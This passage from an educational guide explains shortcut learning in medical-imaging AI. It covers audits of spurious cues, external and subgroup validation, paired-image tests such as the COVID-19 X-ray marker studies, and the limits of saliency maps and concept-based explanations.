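The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that networks detect the cue perfectly and that its link to the label reverses completely, whereas a new clinic's images might just lack the cue. It also applies to only one attribute and one type of model, so it is an approximate bound, and worse results are possible. Still, it gives a reason to spend time on an attribute whose utility looks negligible. Drenkow and colleagues warn against judging utility by a fixed threshold, because the values are hard to compare across datasets.

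Pavlak and colleagues' tests with artificial artefacts offer some evidence that the ranking predicts harm. The researchers tested 36 combinations of artefact and correlation strength, and their method flagged 32 of them. The four it missed all involved mild image compression, which changed the models' AUC by less than 0.001 on average. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses. However, the researchers planted these artefacts themselves, and real cues may not follow the same pattern as closely.

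Missing values in tables can also be cues. In records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, Drenkow and colleagues found that many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Some attributes had enough utility to allow a worst-case loss of about 0.2. As with the pneumonia patients' blood tests, a missing value may reflect how staff judged the patient's condition.

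### What an audit can miss

An audit can only find attributes that someone has recorded. The skin-lesion audit included no field for the camera, and the problem surfaced because image size and year happened to stand in for it. A team can't count on such luck. The cases above suggest asking for:

- the hospital and department;
- the individual device, since a model name would not have separated the photoacoustic devices;
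- the date and the scanner settings;
- how urgent the request was, which may be in the scheduling system instead of the image file;
- any visible additions, such as rulers, ink or metal tokens;
- which values are missing.

G-AUDIT's skin-lesion analysis left out images with missing attributes. If one clinic rarely recorded skin colour, most of its images would be excluded and the audit could miss a cue specific to that clinic.

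An audit that examines attributes one at a time can also miss cues that depend on a combination of them. In the star-and-moon pictures described earlier, each shape appeared only in its own pair of diagonally opposite corners. If all four corners were equally common and an auditor recorded "left or right" and "top or bottom" as separate attributes, each would have a utility of exactly 0, even though the two together determine the label. Auditing plausible combinations, such as scanner with department, would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly and each has fewer images.

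Controlling for the label can hide a cue that closely tracks it. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, as was largely true of some early COVID-19 datasets, the label fully determines the source. The conditional formula then gives a detectability of zero, even if the source is obvious in the images. Pavlak and colleagues saw a milder form of this, with detectability falling as utility rose. A utility close to 1 is therefore a warning sign regardless of the detectability score. No analysis of such a dataset can distinguish the effects of the disease from those of the image source, so the team needs positive and negative images from the same source.

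Finally, an audit measures the risk that a model will rely on a cue, but it can't show that a particular model does, because no model exists yet. Looking inside a finished model doesn't fully settle the question either. Drenkow and colleagues took a trained skin-lesion classifier, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict the year of collection. The new layer scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The classifier had evidently retained information about the year, but it may not have used that information to decide which lesions were malignant.

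### Comparing several detectors

Once a team has a trained network, or has downloaded one to build on, it can run other detectors on the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it condenses each image. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, bundle more than 20 detection methods in free software and benchmark 13 of them. In their formulation, E is the embedding, A an attribute such as sex, and Y the label, and a possible shortcut exists when

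I(E; A|Y) > 0

This means the embedding still carries information about the attribute after taking the label into account, which is close to Pavlak and colleagues' idea of detectability. The detectors approximate this in different ways, for example by trying to predict the attribute from the embedding, looking for clusters, or comparing error rates between groups.

The benchmark is most useful for showing where the detectors fail. Cajas and colleagues tested 12 methods on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut, and three of them reported one every time. Requiring at least 7 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but the same rule would have missed a weak planted shortcut, which only 5 methods flagged, presumably including the three that always do. At most 8 methods flagged stronger shortcuts, because the other four never flagged anything in artificial data of this kind.

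Excluding the three faulty detectors also weakens the results on real chest X-rays. On CheXpert, a large public collection, Cajas and colleagues report that 6 to 8 of 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on which of seven networks produced the embeddings. Without the faulty three, 3 to 5 of 10 flagged sex, and 3 or 4 flagged each of age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another institution, 2 or 3 of the 10 flagged sex, and 2 flagged each of age and race. The software's developers interpret this as evidence that information about patients' demographics is detectable at both institutions. That seems reasonable, but at most half of the remaining detectors flagged any given attribute, which is a much weaker result than "8 of 13" suggests.

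The detectors' results are also not independent of one another. In both collections, the methods that flagged age in each network were the same ones that flagged race. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences between the attributes. A team that uses several detectors should first run them on data with no shortcut, discard any that still report one, and then examine the underlying scores as well as the number of detectors that flag an attribute. It should also check for cues other than sex, age and race, the only attributes in the chest X-ray benchmark, because some of the strongest cues in the hip and pneumonia studies came from the scanner and the hospital.

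## Testing the trained model on new hospitals, subgroups and altered images

To find out whether a trained model uses a cue that an audit has flagged, a team needs test images in which the cue and the label no longer go together. There are three ways to get them:

- External validation uses images from institutions that supplied none of the training data, where the link may be weaker, absent or reversed.
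- Subgroup testing calculates the score separately among patients who share the same value of the cue, such as those scanned on one machine.
- Paired-image testing changes the cue in an image, leaves everything else alone and compares the model's two outputs.

External validation can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Testing subgroups or paired images requires researchers to suspect a particular shortcut first, but it gives much more information about that shortcut.

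### COVID-19 X-rays at new hospitals

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many of these networks were trained on datasets with the flaw described earlier, in which the positive images come from one source and the negative images from another. The researchers built one dataset the same way and a second that they expected to be safer.

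| Dataset | Main source of positive images | Source of negative images |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 408 X-rays collected from scientific papers and websites | 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital |
| Valencia | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia, taken in a different period |

DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard image network on each of two datasets, then tested it on unused images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. They report that both networks had AUCs above 0.99 on the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other. A 2021 news article from the University of Washington's Allen School described the networks' accuracy as "reduced by half", which is easy to misread as a halving of the AUC. The AUC's margin over chance (0.5) fell by roughly half.

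The Valencia dataset was no safer, even though one research team had published both of its collections and all the images came from one region.

AUC can fall for reasons other than a shortcut. The network might have been too complex, so the researchers tried two simpler models, which did no better. The label "COVID-19" might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Most of the mixed dataset's positive images came from scientific papers, which probably favour cases with visible disease. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had lungs that looked normal. When the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap in AUC remained.

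They then looked for the cues using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. Other highlighted areas included the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, and arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites.

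The researchers also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but it also frequently added or removed the side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed on the redrawn images. The classifiers must have relied on something the network had changed, but this experiment alone can't show whether that was the lungs or the markers.

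*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports a similar fall, from an AUC of 0.96 on unused images from the training source to 0.63 on an unseen source. It also lists how earlier published results were tested. One AUC of 0.99 came from testing on the training data, and one of 0.95 came from mixing all the sources before splitting them into training and test sets. The COVID-19 patients in such studies were over 40 on average, and the paper suggests that networks may have used signs of age to separate them from the comparison group.

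### When a new hospital has the same confounder

Even the external AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may overstate how well the networks detected signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these performed well on the other dataset too. Patients' position also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could have relied on this shortcut and still scored well in external validation. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the COVID-19 networks' performance came from real signs of disease.

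The beam direction shows how much depends on the choice of external data. X-rays can pass through the chest from back to front (PA) or from front to back (AP), and staff often use AP for patients who are too ill to stand. In the Valencia dataset, 58.1% of the images in the positive collection were AP, compared with 4.7% in the negative collection. A rule that labelled every AP image "COVID-19" would have a sensitivity of 58.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%, which gives an AUC of

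(1 + 0.581 − 0.047) / 2 ≈ 0.77

At another hospital with the same imaging practices, this rule would again reach about 0.77 without using any information from the lungs. In the mixed dataset, AP images made up 26% of the mainly positive collection and 40% of the negative one, so the rule would separate the two with an AUC of about 0.43, which is worse than chance. A model that relies on this shortcut can therefore pass or fail external validation depending on which hospital supplies the images. Before choosing an external site, a team should find out whether it treats and images its patients in the same way as the training hospitals. Testing at a second hospital that also uses AP for its sickest patients gives a realistic estimate of how the model will perform there, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model relies on the shortcut.

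Careful collection of images seems to help. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks designed to detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast, could separate positive from negative COVID-19 images. They could in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was from BIMCV, the group behind the Valencia positives. This result is consistent with the earlier audit, which paired BIMCV's positives with negatives from a separate collection. The three datasets may still contain cues that the paper didn't test.

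A systematic review of COVID-19 imaging models, covering papers and preprints from January to early October 2020, suggests that the problem was widespread. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic as finding a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as one major reason. The models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

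### Patients with and without a chest drain

Subgroup testing can reveal a shortcut within a single hospital's data. It works like the comparison within each hospital in the two-hospital example, and it can use any cue recorded for each image.

Chest drains are a good example because they are a result of the diagnosis. In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or fully collapses. Doctors often insert a drain, a tube that lets the air out, and it is visible on later X-rays. A model trained on those X-rays can learn to detect the drain. But patients with a drain have usually been diagnosed already, so the model is most needed for patients without one.

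Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a pneumothorax, 80 of whom have a drain, and 900 patients without one, 45 of whom have a drain for another reason. (These numbers are invented.) A model that looks only for drains would get these results:

| Patients with a pneumothorax | Patients without a pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.875 |
| With a drain | Without a drain | 1.0 |
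| Without a drain | Without a drain | 0.5 |
| Without a drain | With a drain | 0 |

The third row is the relevant one for a doctor looking for untreated cases, even though the overall AUC of 0.875 looks respectable. The table also shows why splitting the ill patients by whether they have a drain is not enough, since the patients they are compared with need to have the same drain status.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) used this kind of design on real X-rays. The researchers trained a network on the public CheXpert collection and built three test scenarios with different combinations of pneumothorax and chest drain. They ran the scenarios on X-rays from both CheXpert and the US National Institutes of Health, so the study combined subgroup testing with external validation.

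Finding out which patients belong in which subgroup is often the hard part. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* lists three approaches from earlier research. In schema completion, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label the images accordingly. In error auditing, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, such as missed cases that all lack a drain. In algorithmic measurement, software groups similar images. Schema completion takes the most work but gives the clearest answer, because a group found by software may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise.

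### Tumour grade and gene mutations

A larger recent example comes from pathology, where doctors examine stained slices of tumour under a microscope. Researchers have trained networks to predict a tumour's biomarkers from digital images of these slices. A biomarker is a measurable trait, such as a gene mutation, that can guide treatment, and finding it normally takes a separate laboratory test. *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (The Pathologist, 2026) describes a study of 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, conducted by researchers at the University of Warwick and elsewhere. Several models did well overall, but their scores often fell substantially within subgroups that shared a related biomarker, a tumour grade or a similar number of mutations.

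Biomarkers often occur together. For example, colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, frequently also have a mutation in the BRAF gene. In their replies in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, the researchers report that models predicting MSI did much worse when tested separately on patients with and without the BRAF mutation, and that models predicting BRAF showed a similar pattern when patients were split by MSI. Immunotherapy may work against tumours with MSI, whereas doctors treat the BRAF mutation with drugs that block the BRAF protein and related signals. A model that confuses the two biomarkers could have a high AUC and still point to the wrong treatment.

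Tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks, caused a similar problem. The researchers trained two models to predict mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, in endometrial cancer. Both models used image features from TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides. They then tested both models on TCGA, the cancer collection used for development, and on CPTAC, an outside collection.

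| Model | TCGA, all patients | TCGA, high grade only | CPTAC, all patients | CPTAC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, several biomarkers at once | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The AUC fell in both collections when the analysis included only patients with high-grade tumours, so differences in grade had contributed to the overall score. In the outside collection, logistic regression then did barely better than chance. Training one network on several biomarkers together did not solve the problem.

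Another TP53 model did even worse, with its AUC among high-grade patients falling from 0.70 in TCGA to 0.36 in CPTAC. The researchers attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade than lower-grade tumours in TCGA, while the opposite is true in CPTAC. That can explain a fall across all patients, but it is less convincing within the high-grade group, where a model that used only the grade would have an AUC of 0.5. The correlation with some other feature may also have reversed, or the group may have been too small for a reliable estimate.

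The most widely reported result compares the networks with a much simpler method. The university's press release, which Technology Networks republished as *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, gives "accuracy scores" of just over 80% for AI systems on certain tasks and around 75% for tumour grade alone. These figures are probably AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75, because the researchers told Nature Biomedical Engineering's reviewers that they measured AUC. If so, the 80% figure is not the share of patients the networks classified correctly. Either way, a pathologist's existing grade gave most of the same information. Any team can easily make this comparison by training a small model on the suspected cue alone and checking how much the deep network adds.

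### Other reasons for a lower score within subgroups

A lower score within subgroups can have causes other than a spurious correlation. A reviewer for Nature Biomedical Engineering asked whether differences between patient populations could explain the results, so the researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis with White patients only. The AUC for predicting oestrogen receptor status, which shows whether hormone treatment may work, still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in the lowest grade, so race is unlikely to explain the fall.

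They also trained separate models for each grade of breast cancer, and the AUC for TP53 fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. This result is harder to interpret because each model had fewer patients to learn from, which alone might explain the drop. Testing one model within each grade avoids this problem.

Unlike a hospital mark, a tumour's grade can reflect its biology. If a mutation makes cells look more abnormal, comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the mutation's real effect as well as the misleading part. A fall in AUC then shows that the model depends on features associated with grade, but it can't show that all of those features are irrelevant. A model that mostly detects grade might help decide which tumours to send for genetic testing first, but it would be a poor replacement for the test.

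Small subgroups also give uncertain results. With 20 positive and 80 negative patients, the 95% margin of error around an AUC of 0.75 is about 0.13 in either direction, by a standard approximation. A team that finds 0.75 in one subgroup and 0.65 in another of that size has little evidence of a real difference. Teams should decide which subgroups to examine before seeing the results, since testing dozens of small groups will almost always turn up one that looks bad.

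A good AUC in every subgroup can be misleading too, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model scores the lungs accurately but adds the same amount to the score of every patient with a drain. This doesn't change the AUC among patients with drains or among patients without them. But a hospital that uses one threshold for everybody will get more false alarms among patients with drains and more missed cases among those without. The team should also report sensitivity and false-positive rate in each subgroup, at the threshold the hospital will use.

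### Changing only the suspected cue

Patients in different subgroups usually differ in more than one way. Paired images avoid this problem because both versions show the same patient. If x is the original image and x′ is the same image with the cue changed, the effect of the cue is

Δ = f(x′) − f(x)

where f is the model's output. A team averages Δ over many pairs and also counts how often the change moves a patient across the decision threshold.

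DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the cues their COVID-19 networks used by altering X-rays. They swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones. The model's outputs are in log odds, and the right-hand columns show them as probabilities.

| Change | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
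|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the marker from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 50% |
| Positive image given the marker from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | above 99.99% | about 99% |
| Negative image with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | about 0.8% |

Any edit might disturb a network, so the researchers also swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size and counted how many had a larger effect than the real change. If r of n patches did, the p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce the result, is (r + 1) / (n + 1). The p-value was 0.005 for the marker added to the negative image, because 4 of the 1,000 random patches raised the output more, and 0.001 for the marker added to the positive image, because none lowered it more. The networks were therefore responding to the markers and the shoulders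 specifically, rather than to any disturbance in the picture.

Changing one marker raised the network's predicted probability of disease from near zero to about 50%, while the other two changes would not alter the diagnosis at a threshold of 50%. These results are for individual images, so they show that the network can respond to the markers but not how many patients it would misdiagnose because of them. Janizek told the Allen School that problems "only become clear once you look at many images".

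Skin cancer networks can be given a version of this test without digital editing. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with a surgical pen before removing it. If they mark malignant moles more often than harmless ones, a network trained on the photographs can learn to associate ink with cancer. The audit of the HAM10000 skin collection, described earlier, listed ink as a concern. To test a trained network, a clinic can photograph each mole, draw the usual markings next to it and photograph it again. Harmless moles are the most useful for this test. If the lighting and distance stay the same, any harmless mole that the network calls malignant only after the marking is a false alarm caused by the ink. A third photograph, taken after wiping off the ink, would help to check that the lighting and distance had not changed.

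Some cues are much harder to change than ink. The photoacoustic devices described earlier remained recognisable after five corrections, so an image edited to look as if it came from another device could still carry traces of the original. If the output stays the same after such an edit, the network may not be using the device as a cue, or it may be using a trace that the edit missed. Moving a patient's shoulders in an image can create a body that no hospital would ever see, and the network's reaction to that image may be a poor guide to its reaction to real ones.

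### How to interpret a pass or a failure

External validation can fail for ordinary reasons, such as differences in staining, scanners, tissue preparation and patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review. The review also notes that laboratories use different tests to define the same biomarker, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between labels. If performance falls at a new hospital, a team can compare results across subgroups to narrow down the cause, then use paired images to test whether the model relies on a particular cue.

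| Test | A pass shows | A pass does not show | A failure shows | A failure does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | The model works at the sites tested | That it relies on the disease, since the sites may share a confounder | The original score does not carry over to the new site | Whether the cause is a shortcut, different equipment, different patients or different labels |
| Subgroups with the cue held constant | The model can rank patients without help from that cue | That it ignores the cue when one threshold applies to everyone | Differences in the cue, or in something that accompanies it, raised the overall score | That the cue is medically irrelevant, or which feature the model uses |
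| Paired images | That particular change has little effect on the images tested | That the model ignores other cues, or other traces of the same confounder | The change itself alters the output, if a control edit does not | How many patients the model misjudges because of the cue, or that it ignores the disease |

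## What explanations of a model can and cannot reveal

Subgroup and paired-image tests only work once somebody suspects a particular cue. Explanation methods might help a developer spot a shortcut without suspecting it first, because they produce a picture or score meant to show what a trained network's output depends on. Some have found real shortcuts, but experiments on deliberately spoiled networks show that these methods also miss shortcuts and highlight cues a network never used.

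### How software computes a saliency map

The simplest saliency map uses the same calculus as training. In training, software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. For a gradient map, it holds the parameters fixed and works out how a small change in each pixel of an image x would alter the network's score S for one class, such as "pneumonia":

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

The gradient of a model's score gives one number per pixel, which the software displays as brightness. For a model with two inputs and the score 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the gradients are 3 and 0.5, so the first input looks six times as important. In a deep network the gradients differ from image to image, and they describe only the effect of small changes to the input. If a metal token in an X-ray has already pushed the network's score close to its maximum, dimming the token slightly may not change the score. The token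 then looks unimportant on the map, even if removing it would reverse the diagnosis.

Grad-CAM is coarser. The last filter layer of a convolutional network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever a filter has found its pattern. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, set out the calculation, where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is its number of cells:

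1. Find the gradient of the score S with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get its weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: ReLU( Σₖ αₖAᵏ ).

The software then stretches the grid over the image. In an invented network with two feature maps, one map has a 4 in the top-left cell, where the radiographer's marker is, and a weight of 0.5. The other has a 3 in the bottom-right cell, where the lung is clear, and a weight of −0.2. The totals are 2 at the top left and −0.6 at the bottom right, which the software sets to 0. The finished map highlights the marker but does not show that the clear lung counted against the disease.

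A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides the output score among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share.

Concept-based methods drop the map and measure how much a named property matters. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a skin-cancer network uses rulers. They collect images with and without rulers and record the network's internal activations, a, for each. With q = 1 for a ruler and 0 for none, one way to find the direction in which a ruler shifts the activations is

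v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

The network's sensitivity to rulers in a given image is then the gradient of its score with respect to a, multiplied by v. TCAV, a widely used version, reports the share of images in which this figure is positive. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that all the example images should come from one class. If most of the ruler images show cancer and most of the others don't, the direction will mix rulers with cancer.

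### Reveal2Revise on four medical datasets

Reveal2Revise combines these tools to find a shortcut, describe it, train the network not to use it and test the result. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tried an extended version on three image datasets and one dataset of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The image datasets already contained suspicious objects, and the researchers also added their own artefact to one class in each of the four datasets.

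| Dataset | Task | Artefacts already present | Artefact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 | Melanoma | Plasters, rulers, skin markings | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope |
| HyperKvasir | Abnormalities of the gut | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart | Pacemakers | Extra brightness |
| PTB-XL | Thickened heart muscle, from ECGs | None named | Noise in the first second of one lead |

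To find shortcuts, software computes LRP scores for many images of the same class and groups images with similar scores. An unusual group may mean that the network uses a separate rule for those images. Grouping the pixel-level scores picked out the black circles, which always appear in the same place. It missed the rulers, which can appear anywhere, but grouping scores from a deeper layer found them. A person then has to decide whether each unusual group reflects a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease. This may take a lot of expert time, since Pathak and colleagues list high false-positive rates among the weaknesses of such unsupervised diagnostics.

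The second step computes a concept direction, h, from the suspicious group. Each remaining image gets a score, hᵀa(x), for how far its activations lie in that direction, and an expert reviews the highest-scoring images first. Pahde and colleagues found rulers and pacemakers this way in images that nobody had labelled as containing them. The same direction can produce a map of where the artefact is in an image.

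The third step retrains the network to stop using the artefact. Of the methods the researchers compared, the most successful overall penalised the network for being sensitive to the direction h. The last step measures accuracy on clean images and again after adding the artefact to images from every class. These are the results for ResNet-50 with the artefacts the researchers had added:

| Added artefact | Accuracy on clean images, without → with penalty | Accuracy with artefact everywhere | Share of LRP relevance on the artefact |
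|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle (skin) | 87% → 86% | 28% → 76% | 55% → 42% |
| Timestamp (gut) | 97% → 97% | 62% → 96% | 51% → 34% |
| Brightness (chest) | 81% → 82% | 44% → 79% | Not measured |

The accuracy figures are good evidence that the networks had relied on the artefacts and then relied on them much less. The LRP maps did not reflect this improvement well. In the skin images, accuracy with the circle present almost tripled, while the circle's share of the relevance fell only from 55% to 42%. In the gut images, another method, which removes the direction h from the activations, reduced the timestamp's share to 18%. It was less accurate than the penalty both with the timestamp (92%) and without it (83%), so a team choosing by the maps would have picked the less accurate network.

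Pahde and colleagues report that they detected every artefact they considered, but they knew what they were looking for, so this was an easier test than finding an unknown artefact. They also warn that a dominant shortcut may not stand out. The timestamp and the ECG noise were not always clear outliers, because a rule that a network applies to most images of a class looks normal. Delzer and Bender found that the grouping method struggles with complex features and with datasets in which very few images lack the shortcut. Strong confounding in a small medical dataset produces this imbalance.

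### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map can only help debug a network if it depends on what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the labels of a training set, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They point out that if randomly reassigning the diagnoses of a set of CT scans leaves a map unchanged, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

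Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values while working back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank, gave a mixed result. Scrambling the network also scrambled the positive and negative values in the map, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so a person might have noticed nothing wrong. Several maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

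*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests show about particular methods. When it repeats the parameter test on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, guided backpropagation passes. In a photograph of one bird, almost any map will highlight the bird, whether or not the network has learned anything. The result therefore depends partly on the images, so a hospital should run the test on its own network and scans instead of looking for an approved method. Researchers still use the test on new designs. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), randomising the parameters of a network built to be interpretable patch by patch greatly changed its maps.

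Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps can distinguish a cue that a network uses from one that is only visually prominent. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first group of networks clearly used the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common on both animals. The second group scored 0.89 on both kinds of test images.

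All five mapping methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. Whether a test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training or was evenly distributed explained only 2% to 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without watermarks. Two methods gave the watermark below-average importance when the same pictures were stored with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones.

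The study used pets rather than patients, and it did not include plain gradients or Grad-CAM. The maps also gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been useful. But two of the five methods were versions of LRP, and one used the same settings as a famous 2019 study, which found that a network recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. That network may well have used the watermark, but the map alone was weak evidence for it. The same applies to the left-right letters on the maps of the COVID-19 networks. An edge detector would pick out white letters on a dark background, so the convincing evidence came from swapping the letters.

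### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can look for the tag on the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the developer does not suspect a particular cue. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to images in one class. They considered a network to rely on the cue if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class, and considered a network normal if no cue had this effect on more than 10%.

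The researchers compared each network's maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag. They used a measure of visual similarity and treated scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. Every image in this comparison contained the tag.

| Task and method | Network that relied on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
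| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the network ignored it. With dogs, the gradient maps of the normal network were closer to the ideal. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told whether the network relied on it. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

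They then compared the two kinds of network on images without the tag, as a developer unaware of the tag might, and concluded that no method could conclusively reveal the shortcut. That conclusion is open to some dispute, because the gradient maps of the two networks did differ. Their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak or close to it on the researchers' own scale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. But a difference between maps is hard to use without a normal network for comparison, and a team that had a normal network would use it instead of the one with the shortcut.

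Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model. People who saw only its predictions gave a network with a shortcut a median rating of 4. Those who also saw saliency maps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group with a median below 3 had received both the warning and TCAV scores, in which the concept is explicitly named.

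Many medical cues are not visible. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a way to look for them by comparison. In earlier work, the same researchers compared maps of networks that detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans with maps for sex and race, and used the overlap as evidence that the disease networks were exploiting demographic cues. The comparison doesn't require anyone to see the cue, but someone still has to think of sex or race as a possible cue and have it on record.

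Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed papers published up to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report them.

### The right region for the wrong reason

A Grad-CAM map can show that a network relied on the diseased part of a lung, but not which property of that region it used. Suppose that two feature maps both have a 4 in the same cell. One comes from a filter that responds to cloudy tissue, and the other from a filter that responds to a fine texture left by the scanner's software. One network gives the two maps weights of 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.5. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted feature maps, so that cell gets a 2 for both networks, even though the first detects disease and the second detects the scanner.

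Real images carry such traces everywhere. In the photoacoustic study, a network could recognise the device from a tiny patch. Even an accurate and precise map of any part of such an image therefore marks tissue and device traces together. A concept score could separate the two, but only if someone had thought of the scanner texture and collected examples with and without it.

Changing one property and leaving the rest alone is a more direct test. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a model for making realistic changes to chest X-rays, notes that saliency maps can reveal visible shortcuts but that experts have to review large numbers of maps by hand. Altered images have their own problems, as the last section described. Maps are therefore most useful to developers as an easy way to form suspicions, which they can then check with paired images or subgroups. They are much less useful to a doctor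 deciding whether to trust the network about one patient.

### Should high-stakes models be readable?

One response to unreliable explanations is to stop using opaque models for important decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. She also rejected the common belief that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible when the records have meaningful columns and developers have prepared the data well.

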